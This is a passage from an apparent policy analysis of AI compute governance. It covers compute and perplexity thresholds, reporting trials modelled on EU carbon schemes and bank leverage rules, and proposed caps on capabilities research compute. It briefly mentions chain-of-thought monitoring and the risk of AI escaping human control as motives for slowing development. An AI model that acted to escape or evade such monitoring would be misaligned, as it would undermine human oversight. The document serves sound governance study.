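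The guidelines also exclude exploratory research that leads to more efficient training methods. This makes sense if the aim is to identify risky models, since such research adds nothing directly to any one of them, but it is a serious omission if the aim is to slow the field, because a better method can speed up the development of every later model. A company-wide total would include this research.

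Computation at the time of use is the largest gap in current rules. Many models give better answers when they reason for longer or try a problem several times, so two models with the same training compute can differ in ability depending on how much computation their operators use per answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code of practice attaches any duty to this computation. A single answer takes very little compute compared with training, but all the answers from a widely used system can together take far more than training. Company totals and installed capacity include this computation but cannot show how capable it makes any one system.

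### The objection that compute does not track risk

Some critics reject compute as a measure. The best-known case against it is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. If she is right, a model just above 10^25 FLOP may be no more dangerous than one just below it, and the threshold may soon be out of date. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, recommended thresholds that change over time, additional ways to select models, and clearer rules for measuring FLOP. The Commission's annex has since provided clearer measurement rules for the EU.

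Heim and Koessler, responding directly to the essay, conceded much of this. They wrote that compute correlates imperfectly with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. But they argued that a first filter need not be precise as long as crossing the threshold leads mainly to inexpensive duties. The EU already regulates online platforms this way. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society, although the number of users does not measure how much harm a platform does.

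Later models have given both sides some support. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although it was the later and generally stronger model. This doesn't matter for a filter as long as both models are above the threshold, but a cap set between their compute levels would have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less selective over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10^26, with the number growing faster each year. These are median forecasts from 2025, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But if the trend is right, regulators who keep a fixed threshold will have to examine many more models or spend less time on each.

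### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

A rule could instead count a result of training, such as a model's perplexity after pretraining. Jakub Pachocki proposed basing common limits partly on this measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate its log-perplexity, a tester gives it a text that was not in its training data, takes the logarithm of the probability it assigned to each token that actually followed, averages these logarithms and reverses the sign:

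log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token)

N is the number of tokens in the test. A perfect predictor would score zero. The score is the same as the loss in scaling laws. Assuming natural logarithms, as in the formula, a score of 0.99 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A score of 0.76 lowers that to 2.1 tokens.

OpenAI uses a fixed collection of its own code as the test text. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on it and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. He expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. As an example of a milestone for going beyond a limit, he gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking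 a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

Perplexity's main advantage over compute as a measure is that it also reflects better algorithms. If a developer trains an equally good model with half the operations, the compute used falls but the model's perplexity does not change. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity for this reason.

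Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. Developers use different test texts and training data. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also does not measure gains made outside pretraining, including those from step-by-step reasoning. Finally, nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and near that point a small improvement might mean a large gain in ability.

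Microsoft has shown that different companies' models can be compared, at least under favourable conditions. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a score of 0.819. The two companies' scores are comparable because their models split text into tokens in the same way. For other developers, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested bits per byte, which measures prediction error per byte of text and so does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Anthropic has not published a score. Mowshowitz thinks securities rules may prevent Anthropic from doing so before 14 December, following its recent stock-market listing.

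The gains outside pretraining are a more serious problem. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have permitted most of that progress. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that developers could build a superhuman AI researcher from today's pretrained models through later training alone.

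Other critics doubt the measurements or what they mean. Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may come from how the company measured perplexity. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI had little test text.

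Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could manipulate its score, so technical auditors would have to examine its training methods and data. They also warn of an "overhang", in which companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, without using them in larger models, and progress could jump once someone lifted or broke the limit. They still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay gains time and because developers could improve a first standard later. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well.

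A perplexity limit would also be harder to apply in advance. The developer in the example can report the compute of its 29-day run before it starts, but can only forecast the score, and might discover in the third week that the model was about to cross the limit. Someone would then have to judge whether it had crossed, and Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki does not say who. That judge would need access to the unfinished model and a test text that no developer had used for training.

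## Running a reporting-only period before a limit binds

Once a government has chosen what to count, a reporting-only period, in which no limit yet applies, gives it a baseline for how much companies use. Companies also find out which records they lack, and officials learn which instructions confuse people, how long a return takes to check and whether the software works. The developer with 100,000 chips would have to decide what utilisation to report and which of its synthetic data to count. During the trial it can simply correct a mistake in either, but the same mistake could put it in breach once a cap binds.

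The EU had no reporting-only period when it first capped industrial carbon emissions in 2005, but it included one in 2023 when it extended carbon charges to imports. Bank regulators spent five years testing a limit on bank borrowing, and the evidence from those years shows how companies behave when they know which day someone will check their books.

### An emissions cap without verified data

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, which started on 1 January 2005, governments issue allowances to large power stations and factories, each permitting the emission of one tonne of carbon dioxide. By 30 April every year, operators must surrender enough allowances to cover the previous year's emissions. They can sell spare allowances and must buy any they lack. The total number of allowances is the cap, and their price depends on how scarce companies expect them to be. The first phase, from 2005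 to 2007, was meant for learning, but it had a real cap and a penalty of €40 for each missing allowance.

Governments set that cap without verified emissions figures. They knew their national totals, but the system covered only 30% to 70% of each country's emissions, and before 2005 nobody had a reason to collect data for the plants it covered. So in 2004 officials asked the companies for the data. *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) describes a largely voluntary exercise under severe time pressure. Companies knew that their allowances would depend on their answers, so they had a reason to settle doubtful points in favour of a higher figure. The baselines also differed between countries, with governments averaging two to six recent years and the UK letting companies leave out their lowest year.

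Officials checked the submissions against other information, companies had reason to object to rivals' inflated claims, and the Commission cut 290 million allowances from the national plans.

The first verified emissions figures came out in the spring of 2006. On Monday 24 April an allowance cost €29.20. The next day the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less than their allocations, and the price fell by about a tenth. France and the Walloon region of Belgium then reported similar surpluses. By Friday the price was €13.35, a fall of 54% in four days. The cap was already public, but until then traders had to guess total emissions. According to Ellerman and Buchner, the US trading programme for sulphur dioxide had a similar shock when its first auction revealed lower emissions than the market expected.

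On 15 May the Commission published figures for 21 countries. Their plants had emitted 1,785.3 million tonnes in 2005, against an average of 1,829.5 million allowances a year, according to Mondo Visione's *EU Emissions Trading Scheme Delivers First Verified Emissions Data For Installations* (2006). Emissions were therefore 2.4% below allowances, or about 4% below once Ellerman and Buchner included Poland. The release also revealed administrative faults. Four countries had no working registry, some companies had cancelled their allowances instead of surrendering them, and 849 plants, 647 of them in Italy, had not surrendered enough by the deadline.

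The UK National Audit Office's *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (2009) puts the cap for the whole first phase at 6,542 million tonnes and emissions at 6,093 million, about 7% less. In 2007 an allowance cost less than 20 cents, according to Ifri, a French research institute.

The National Audit Office reported that most experts blamed the surplus on governments for issuing too many allowances, but plants may also have cut their emissions in response to the price. Ellerman and Buchner found that emissions in 2005 were 3.4% below the baseline, although the EU economy had grown by almost 6% since 2002. Either inflated baselines or real reductions would produce that result. *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (Anderson, Di Maria and Convery, 2009) estimated what each country would have emitted without the system and concluded that both had occurred. Such estimates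 remain uncertain without verified data from before 2005. Skipping the baseline stage thus made it hard to set the cap and, later, to tell whether it had worked.

### What changed in the second phase

For 2008 to 2012, the European Commission's *Assessment of national allocation plans* (2006) made the verified 2005 figures the starting point. In simplified form, the Commission calculated the highest cap it would accept from each country as follows:

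Maximum yearly cap = verified 2005 emissions × expected economic growth to 2010 × expected change in carbon intensity + emissions from newly covered plants

Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. A hypothetical country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 2005 and expected 12% economic growth and a 14% fall in carbon intensity would have a cap of 100 × 1.12 × 0.86, or about 96 million tonnes a year. A 5% error in the 2005 figure would make the cap wrong by 5% too, so it mattered that independent verifiers had checked the 2005 data.

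Even with better data, governments asked for too much. Betz, Rogge and Schleich (2006), in *EU emissions trading*, examined 18 draft plans and found that together they were only about 2.6% below 2005 emissions, while the newer member states planned excess allocations of 17% to 31%. A baseline therefore helps only if someone has the power to enforce it, as the Commission did when it rejected such plans.

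The second phase still had other problems that the data did not prevent. Companies could also use credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere, mostly in developing countries. According to the National Audit Office, full use of those credits would have let emissions rise 7% above their 2005 level. Then the recession began, and by March 2009 the price had fallen to around €11.

There is still a case for the EU's approach. In IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006), a Commission official stressed the "learning-by-doing character" of the first phase. The EU obtained verified emissions figures within 17 months of the start, partly because companies needed a verified report to comply. The mistake was also confined to the first phase, because its allowances could not be used in the second, whose own allowances traded at €25 to €28 for some time. Models trained under an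 overly generous compute cap, however, would not expire when the phase ended.

### Reports without payment: the carbon border levy

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism charges importers for the greenhouse gases emitted in making certain goods abroad, including steel, aluminium, cement and fertiliser. For the first 27 months, from October 2023 to December 2025, importers had to report these emissions every quarter but paid nothing for them.

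A large majority of companies missed the first deadline, 31 January 2024, partly because the software arrived late and had technical faults, according to DEHSt, Germany's emissions trading authority. The European Commission (2024) traced some of the trouble to a component that several EU customs systems shared. It gave companies another 30 days if they asked. PwC's *EC allows delayed submission of first CBAM reporting* explains that the Commission imposed no penalties for delays caused by technical errors and let companies correct their reports until 31 July. If payment had been due on the same day as the reports, most importers would have defaulted through little fault of their own.

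The data took longer to fix than the software. An importer has to get emissions figures from its foreign suppliers, who may be unable or unwilling to provide them. Until July 2024 companies could use default values, standard figures the Commission published for each type of product, and PwC reported that most did so at first. In the spring of 2024 almost half of the companies that answered a survey for BusinessEurope's *CBAM implementation* (2024) could not foresee when they would have actual figures. A Deloitte survey found that in the trial's second year about three-quarters of German companies still could report only some of their suppliers' data or none of it (Grostern, *German companies struggling to fulfil CBAM emissions reporting requirements*, 2025).

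The EU changed the levy before anyone had to pay it. According to the Council of the European Union (2025), the quarterly reports and talks with companies had indicated what to simplify and what to strengthen. One change exempts importers of less than 50 tonnes a year. The Commission estimated that this would free about 90% of importers while keeping about 99% of the emissions within the levy.

Liability began on 1 January 2026, but importers can buy certificates for their 2026 imports only from 1 February 2027 and must surrender them by 30 September 2027, according to SteelOrbis' *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. Starting in 2027, they must also hold enough certificates at the end of each quarter to cover at least half of the year's emissions so far.

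Importers can still use default values in the paying stage, but these now include a mark-up that the EU is raising gradually, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues CBAM operational rules and proposes downstream extension*. The UK, which starts a similar levy in January 2027 without a reporting-only stage, also intends to set default values so that importers gain nothing by using them, according to Mondaq's *UK Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*.

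The EU's trial tested how companies collect data but not how anyone checks it, which was a large omission. Accredited verifiers could enter the levy's registry only from 1 September 2026 and will issue their first reports there in January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance*. Importers are therefore already liable for emissions that no verifier has confirmed through that registry.

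Collecting the data should be easier for compute, because the developer in the example holds its own usage logs and can get the rest from its cloud companies rather than from hundreds of foreign steelworks. Checking the figures is no easier, so the trial should include outside auditors from the start, or at least in its last few rounds.

### The leverage ratio and the end of the quarter

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes standards for national regulators to put into law, decided to limit how much banks could lend and invest for each euro of their own capital:

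Leverage ratio = core capital ÷ total exposures

Core capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first. Exposures include loans, securities and derivatives. The minimum ratio of core capital to exposures is 3%, so a bank with €30 billion of core capital can have exposures of up to €1,000 billion.

Banks began reporting their Basel III leverage ratios to supervisors in January 2013 and publishing them in January 2015, and the Basel Committee's 3% minimum took effect in January 2018. The Committee used the confidential stage to revise its definition of exposures in 2014, before investors could compare banks' ratios. Some jurisdictions made the minimum binding later, including the EU, which did so in June 2021.

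Many banks calculated the ratio from their balance sheet on the last day of the quarter, and a bank can shrink its balance sheet for a day, usually by letting repos lapse. In a repo, a bank borrows cash by selling a security and promising to buy it back, often the next morning. If the bank in the example lets €100 billion of repos lapse on the last night of the quarter, its exposures fall to €900 billion and its reported ratio rises from 3.0% to 3.3%. It can borrow the money again the following day, so a ratio averaged over 90 days would hardly change.

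Benjamin Munyan measured the effect with confidential US data in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015). He found that non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one large American repo market at the end of every quarter, about a tenth of that market. Most of his data predate the publication of the leverage ratio, so they show the general effect of quarter-end reporting. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, found in its 2018 annual economic report that the year-end drop in euro-area banks' repo borrowing had grown from more than $35 billion to more than $145 billion since publication began. Some bank taxes and other capital rules also depend on year-end figures, so the leverage ratio may not explain the whole increase. Still, swings were smaller in countries that used averages, such as the United States. In 2019 the Committee decided that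 large banks must also disclose a version of the ratio that uses daily averages for repos and similar transactions.

Banks did much of this before the minimum leverage ratio was binding, because investors and supervisors were already watching the published ratios. A compute regulator should expect companies to act early too once they know it will use their reports, even if the limit is years away.

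### How long the trial should last

None of these periods would be the right length for compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a trial could miss a lot.

| Trial | Length | Growth in training compute over the same time, at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon border levy, reporting only | 27 months | about 23-fold |
| Emissions trading, first phase | 3 years | 64-fold |
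| Leverage ratio, before the minimum | 5 years | about 1,000-fold |
| A six-month compute trial | 6 months | twofold |

The estimate is based on past data, and growth may slow. But even if compute only doubled each year, training runs would be four times as large by the end of a two-year trial, and the models in the first reports would probably be out of date. When the Commission used 2005 as its reference year for emissions, it noted that the EU's total energy use had changed by less than 1% since 2004. AI computing has not been that stable in any recent year.

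A trial needs enough reporting rounds for companies and officials to correct their mistakes. The border levy's nine quarterly rounds took over two years, whereas nine monthly rounds would take nine months. Estimates of the number of companies covered by the largest compute thresholds range from five to 15, few enough that officials could discuss each company's first report with the people who wrote it.

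A short trial may fall between two large training runs. If the developer trains one major model a year, six months of reports might show only experiments and answers to users. To avoid this, the first report could also cover the previous twelve months, using billing records and logs from the software that assigns work to chips. With those records, six to nine months of monthly reports seems reasonable. A second year would give the regulator little more useful information, and the developer would face no limit during that time.

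A government that cannot wait that long could follow the emissions system and set a loose cap from the first day. Suppose it prohibits single runs above 10^27 FLOP while it collects reports. The developer can perform only about 6×10^26 FLOP in six months, so even a run that starts on the first day cannot reach the cap during the trial. The developer would still have to report under a binding rule, and officials could practise handling requests for exceptions. But the provisional cap could become permanent because companies have planned around it.

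### How often to report, and for which dates

Under the border levy's timetable, with quarterly reports due a month after the quarter ends, the government would hear of large training runs too late. If the developer starts its 29-day run on 1 January, it finishes on 29 January and reports the run by 30 April, three months later. It could fit three such runs into the quarter. Monthly reports due a week after the month ends would bring the deadline forward to 7 February, but the run would still be over by then, so companies would have to announce large runs separately, before they start. The abandoned US proposal of 2024 would have had companies report their plans six months ahead.

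The leverage ratio shows why a report should not cover only a single day known in advance. Suppose the developer rents 30,000 of its 100,000 chips and gives them up for the last two days of each quarter. A count on the final day would show 70,000 chips, while the average over the 91-day quarter would be about 99,300. Inspectors could also wait until the quarter ends to choose a day and request its records, so the developer would not know which date to prepare for.

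Total operations over a period are harder to disguise than installed chips, because the total includes every day. Companies can still move work from one period to another. If the government announces that July to December will be the baseline, a developer can postpone a training run from June to July.

### Mistakes and false reports

First reports will contain honest errors. Fining companies for these would mostly encourage cautious, uninformative reports. The border levy sensibly excused delays caused by its own software and allowed months for corrections. It still carried penalties of €10 to €50 for each tonne of unreported emissions.

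A regulator could accept corrections to the first three monthly compute reports without penalty, but punish deliberate falsehood from the first day. A false report during the trial can do harm for years if the government bases a limit on it. Companies should also have to keep the underlying logs so that auditors can check the baseline after the cap takes effect.

The second phase of the emissions system suggests when to stop correcting baselines. Governments could revise a plant's planned allocation as its data improved, but only until they made their final decision. After that, the Commission prohibited changes except in a few cases, such as plant closures, reasoning that a company that had invested in cutting its emissions might otherwise lose the allowances it had saved. A compute regulator should correct a baseline if the original figure was false, but if it also lowers the limit of any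 company that uses less compute than expected, companies will use their full limit to avoid losing it.

### When a high figure earns a higher limit

A company whose past use determines its future limit can raise that limit by overstating its use or by using more. Companies in the emissions system could overstate their emissions in 2004, when they supplied their own baselines. They could also gain by emitting more once many governments based their next allocations on 2005 emissions, because companies could then expect later emissions to count towards later allocations. Neuhoff (2006) found several kinds of perverse incentives in those allocation plans and argued that companies needed credible evidence that free allocation would shrink.

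For compute, overstatement could be as simple as choosing a convenient utilisation. Suppose that a government sets each company's yearly limit 20% below its reported baseline:

- At its true utilisation of 40%, the developer performs 1.26×10^27 FLOP a year, so its limit is 1.01×10^27.
- If it claims 50%, its baseline is 1.58×10^27 FLOP and its limit 1.26×10^27.

The second limit equals the company's current use, so it no longer requires a cut, even though the 25% overstatement is within the 30% margin in the EU guidelines.

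Developers can also raise their compute use more easily than factories can raise their emissions. A steel mill that wants to emit more has to buy ore and find customers for the steel. A developer can run almost any calculation on idle chips, and its main extra cost is electricity.

The surest remedy is to make the limit independent of a company's own reports, as a flat cap does. If the cap is on total use, auctioning allowances does the same, and the EU planned to auction at least half of its emissions allowances from 2013. If a government wants individual baselines, it can choose a period that ended before it announced the rule, as the Montreal Protocol did in 1987 by using figures from 1986. Companies then can't raise their baselines by using more compute, although they can still misreport how much they used. They will also complain that the baseline is out of date, and those that have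 doubled their chips since will be partly right.

Default values need similar care. A regulator might assume 50% utilisation for any company that doesn't document its own. That raises the company's compute count, which is strict when the regulator checks a run against a cap but generous when it calculates a baseline. To ensure that companies never benefit from missing records, the regulator would have to assume a low figure for the baseline, perhaps 30%, and a high one for compliance.

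Where the same report also determines which duties apply, exaggerating compute use can subject a developer to more of them. If the developer claims 50% utilisation to raise its yearly baseline, it should have to use 50% for its training runs too. That would put the 29-day run well above the threshold in California and New York.

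## Reporting how companies divide their compute, then capping the research share

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed capping only the share of compute that goes into making AI more capable, which would leave companies free to serve more customers. Companies would first report how they divide their compute among research, customers and other uses, and outside auditors would check the reports. The cap would be the same percentage for every company, so none could get a higher limit by inflating its past use. A company could still gain by mislabelling its current work, and most doubts about the proposal concern this risk.

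### What companies would record and publish

Larsen and Dean propose that each company keep a database of all the work its chips do, measured in GPU-hours (one hour's use of one AI chip). A developer with 100,000 chips would have to account for 33.6 million GPU-hours every two weeks. The entry for a research job would include the type of chip, the time, the person responsible, the code, the datasets and any AI agent that started the job. The entry for an answer to a customer would include the model, the amount of text and whether the company will later train on the exchange.

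Counting chip-hours avoids the dispute over utilisation that affects FLOP estimates, but it doesn't capture gains in efficiency. If a developer raised the utilisation of its research chips from 40% to 50%, it would get a quarter more computation out of the same hours.

The company then converts the hours on different chips to one unit. Suppose a company does its research on 20,000 newer chips and serves customers with 60,000 H100s. If it counts each newer chip as two H100s, research takes 40% of its compute. At a ratio of 1.5, the share falls to 33%, although the work is the same. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in such accounting create loopholes, and they want standards that companies and countries can apply consistently.

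Next, AI systems and staff sort the entries into "capabilities" work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models, and running existing models to help with any of these. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes AI safer.

The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, such as spare chips, machines that are down and new racks not yet in service. Counting idle chips raises a percentage cap because it enlarges the total. If 7,000 of the developer's 100,000 chips are idle, a 15% cap is 15,000 chips when idle chips are counted and 13,950 when they are not.

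The fortnightly report would contain the resulting split, the method, the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities work.

According to Lifland, the auditor has to establish that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims and that the company isn't using any others. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute in its list of what outsiders can verify now or in the near future.

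### From reports to a cap

The proposal gives an example of one company's report before and after a cap. The table's last two columns apply the percentages from that report to the developer with 100,000 chips.

| Use of compute | Before | After | Chips before | Chips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | 64,000 | 19,000 |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
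| Other customer use | 19% | 51% | 19,000 | 51,000 |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% | 4,000 | 11,000 |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% | 4,000 | 11,000 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 7,000 | 7,000 |

The cap covers the first two rows, whose combined share falls from 66% to 20%. Customer use counts toward the cap when the company trains on the exchanges, because they help make the next model more capable.

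Larsen and Dean's estimate of the effect assumes a stricter cap of 15%, which would allow the developer 15,000 chips on average, or about 5 million GPU-hours every two weeks. Its 29-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million GPU-hours. If the cap applied to each two-week period, the run would last 193 days, and the developer could do no other capabilities research in that time. If the cap applied to the yearly average, the developer could put every chip on the run, finish in 29 days and have almost half of its allowance left. A law would therefore have to state the averaging period as well as the percentage.

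The 15% cap would also free 51,000 chips for other work, worth about $890 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. The developer could probably find customers for that capacity. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the price of renting H100s on one-year contracts has risen 60% in the past year. But if the developer rented the chips to a rival that the cap did not cover, the research might move there.

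### The options of August 2026

Three months earlier, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had described four ways to slow AI development within the United States. They had worked on them for less than a week and called them tentative.

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving their most advanced models. The government could enforce this by requiring them to use all their compute to serve customers.
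- **Minimum shares.** At least 70% of compute might go to customers and 25% to safety research that the company publishes. The developer would have 5,000 chips left for capabilities research, and its 29-day run would take about 19 months.
- **Older models for research.** Companies could use an AI model to help with AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
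- **A risk limit.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

Lifland and colleagues suggested introducing these roughly in order, but using either the minimum shares or the older-models rule, not both. They considered the risk limit the best of the four if done well, because a company could keep advancing while it was safe to do so and would benefit from choosing safer designs. They saw its main drawback as the need for assessors to rely on judgement. Companies would try to influence that judgement, and a hostile government could use it against a company it disliked. A cap on the share of compute is the same for every company, and an auditor can more easily show that a company has exceeded it.

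Their main objection to a constant percentage also applies to the later 15% cap. They would rather gain time when AI systems are more dangerous but could also help more with safety research, whereas the cap gains most of its time while the systems are still relatively weak.

### The estimate of a one-year delay

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes very fast. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from escaping human control, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

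A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Suppose that the developer's compute grows at one of these rates and that, without a cap, research keeps its 66% share. With fourfold growth, 15% of the developer's compute in 13 months will equal 66% of its compute today. With threefold growth, this takes 16 months. The cap would put research compute a little over a year behind. The calculation doesn't show how strongly progress depends on compute, and a company might partly compensate by choosing its experiments more carefully.

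Lifland and colleagues also think the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most. They estimate that it leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress depends on American models and algorithms. If they overestimate that dependence, the United States could lose its lead because of the cap before the year was over.

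The estimate also assumes that companies comply. Larsen and Dean consider their basic process too weak to verify an actual slowdown, since a company under a cap has far more reason to cheat than one that only reports. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a developer that reports 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If it means 6% of the reported share, the true figure would be no more than about 16%. No company appears to have tried the full process yet, so there is no practical evidence of how large the error would be.

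### Why the cap covers experiments as well as training runs

A simpler rule would delay only large training runs, without restricting other research. Lifland argues that this would achieve much less, because it would leave the same overhang of unused algorithms as a perplexity limit would.

Suppose a rule delays the developer's 10^26 FLOP run by a year, and in the meantime its researchers halve the compute needed for a given result. The run then produces a model that would have taken 2×10^26 FLOP a year earlier. The public would see no new model for a year and then a larger jump than usual. During that year, the better algorithms could leak to other companies, or China could steal them. A cap on all capabilities research also slows the search for better algorithms, because researchers need compute to run experiments.

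Anthropic is a small, current example. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and that Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, but by no means all. By the company's own account, then, Lifland's mechanism is at work, but Amodei's statement also suggests that delaying pretraining alone has some effect. More progress could accumulate over a year.

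Holding back software creates a different stockpile, one of compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises an earlier AI Futures Project plan, in which the United States and China would pause software progress while building huge amounts of compute. If the agreement collapsed, that compute would speed up the explosion the agreement was meant to prevent. The research cap has a milder form of the same problem, since the developer keeps all its chips and goes on buying more. When the cap ended, the developer could immediately go from 15,000 research chips back to 66,000, more than a fourfold increase. Lifland and colleagues accept that compute can build up, but worry about it more for international agreements, which could last for years or decades.

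### The line between safety and capabilities research

Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities research. Much of the difficulty comes from work that improves both safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, reduces some risks and makes the model more useful. This counts as capabilities work under their broad definition, so a company at its cap would have to give up some other research to do it. A narrower definition would protect such safety work but give companies more room to relabel ordinary research as safety.

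The sample of 30 projects is meant to discourage relabelling, and projects that use more compute are more likely to be in it. Suppose that the developer reports 11,000 chips of non-capabilities research, as in the table, but 1,000 of them are really improving its next model. Each draw then has a 1 in 11 chance of picking a mislabelled project, and the chance that at least one of the 30 is mislabelled is:

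1 − (10/11)^30 = about 94%

The calculation is encouraging, but it only covers whether the project is selected. Someone still has to recognise what the project really is from a description the company wrote.

The August paper tried to avoid such judgements by proposing that companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company would then gain little by hiding capabilities work there, because it would pay for the compute and its competitors would share the benefit. But researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best models for fear of revealing how those models work. Lifland and colleagues therefore proposed starting with a 5% minimum, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Auditors could approve exceptions, and the government would raise the minimum to perhaps 25% once the arrangement worked. Starting with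 a lenient requirement seems a sensible way to test a definition, and it would work for the research cap too.

### Outside compute and executives' incentives

A company can get research done without using its own chips. It might buy training data that a contractor generated with AI, or run experiments on another company's models. Larsen and Dean count outside compute among the loopholes that concern them most, since executives could exploit it without directly lying. They recommend that each report state explicitly that the company isn't using outside compute in these ways, so that companies can't just leave it out.

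Even the chips a company openly rents are hard to track. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that Anthropic gets computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, has deals with SpaceX, and spreads its work across four makes of chip. An auditor could compare the company's logs with its suppliers' bills to find hours missing from the logs, but this wouldn't show what the chips did in those hours.

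Misreporting could also be profitable. Larsen and Dean would start by putting the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, where a violation can cost up to $1 million. Two weeks' use of 10,000 chips is worth $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a company could expect to pay the maximum penalty for each false report and still make millions. They therefore want to move the reports as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as companies' financial statements or a new regulation.

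Even with stronger penalties, executives might deceive the auditor, or staff might hide work from the executives. But Larsen and Dean expect that chief executives and boards who are liable for the figures would check them carefully themselves.

### Commercial secrecy and competition law

Competitors could learn a good deal from a split published every two weeks. If the developer's capabilities share rose from 64% to 90% and stayed there for a month, rivals could guess that a large training run was under way. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less essential than verification, so a law could require that auditors receive the full split and the public receive a delayed or rounded version. The public would then depend more on the auditors.

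Customers also have secrets, and some have contracts under which the AI company keeps no record of their exchanges. Larsen and Dean's log would list the model used and the amount of text for these customers, but would include no transcript. The auditor would know how much compute had gone into the answers, but could not read them to check whether the customer was really doing research for the company.

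Companies that agreed on a cap among themselves would also face legal risks. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that US antitrust law could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. The law firm also lists risks involving trade secrets and directors' duties to shareholders. Separate disclosures should raise fewer antitrust questions, because they do not commit any company to produce less. A cap imposed by Congress would also be legally safer for companies than a private agreement.

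### Reactions and disclosures so far

No AI lab or auditing firm appears to have replied directly to the November proposal. The most developed alternative, from the US think tank Institute for Progress, would restrict research only after automated AI research crossed a defined risk threshold. Companies would then have an incentive to shift compute and talent towards safety or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

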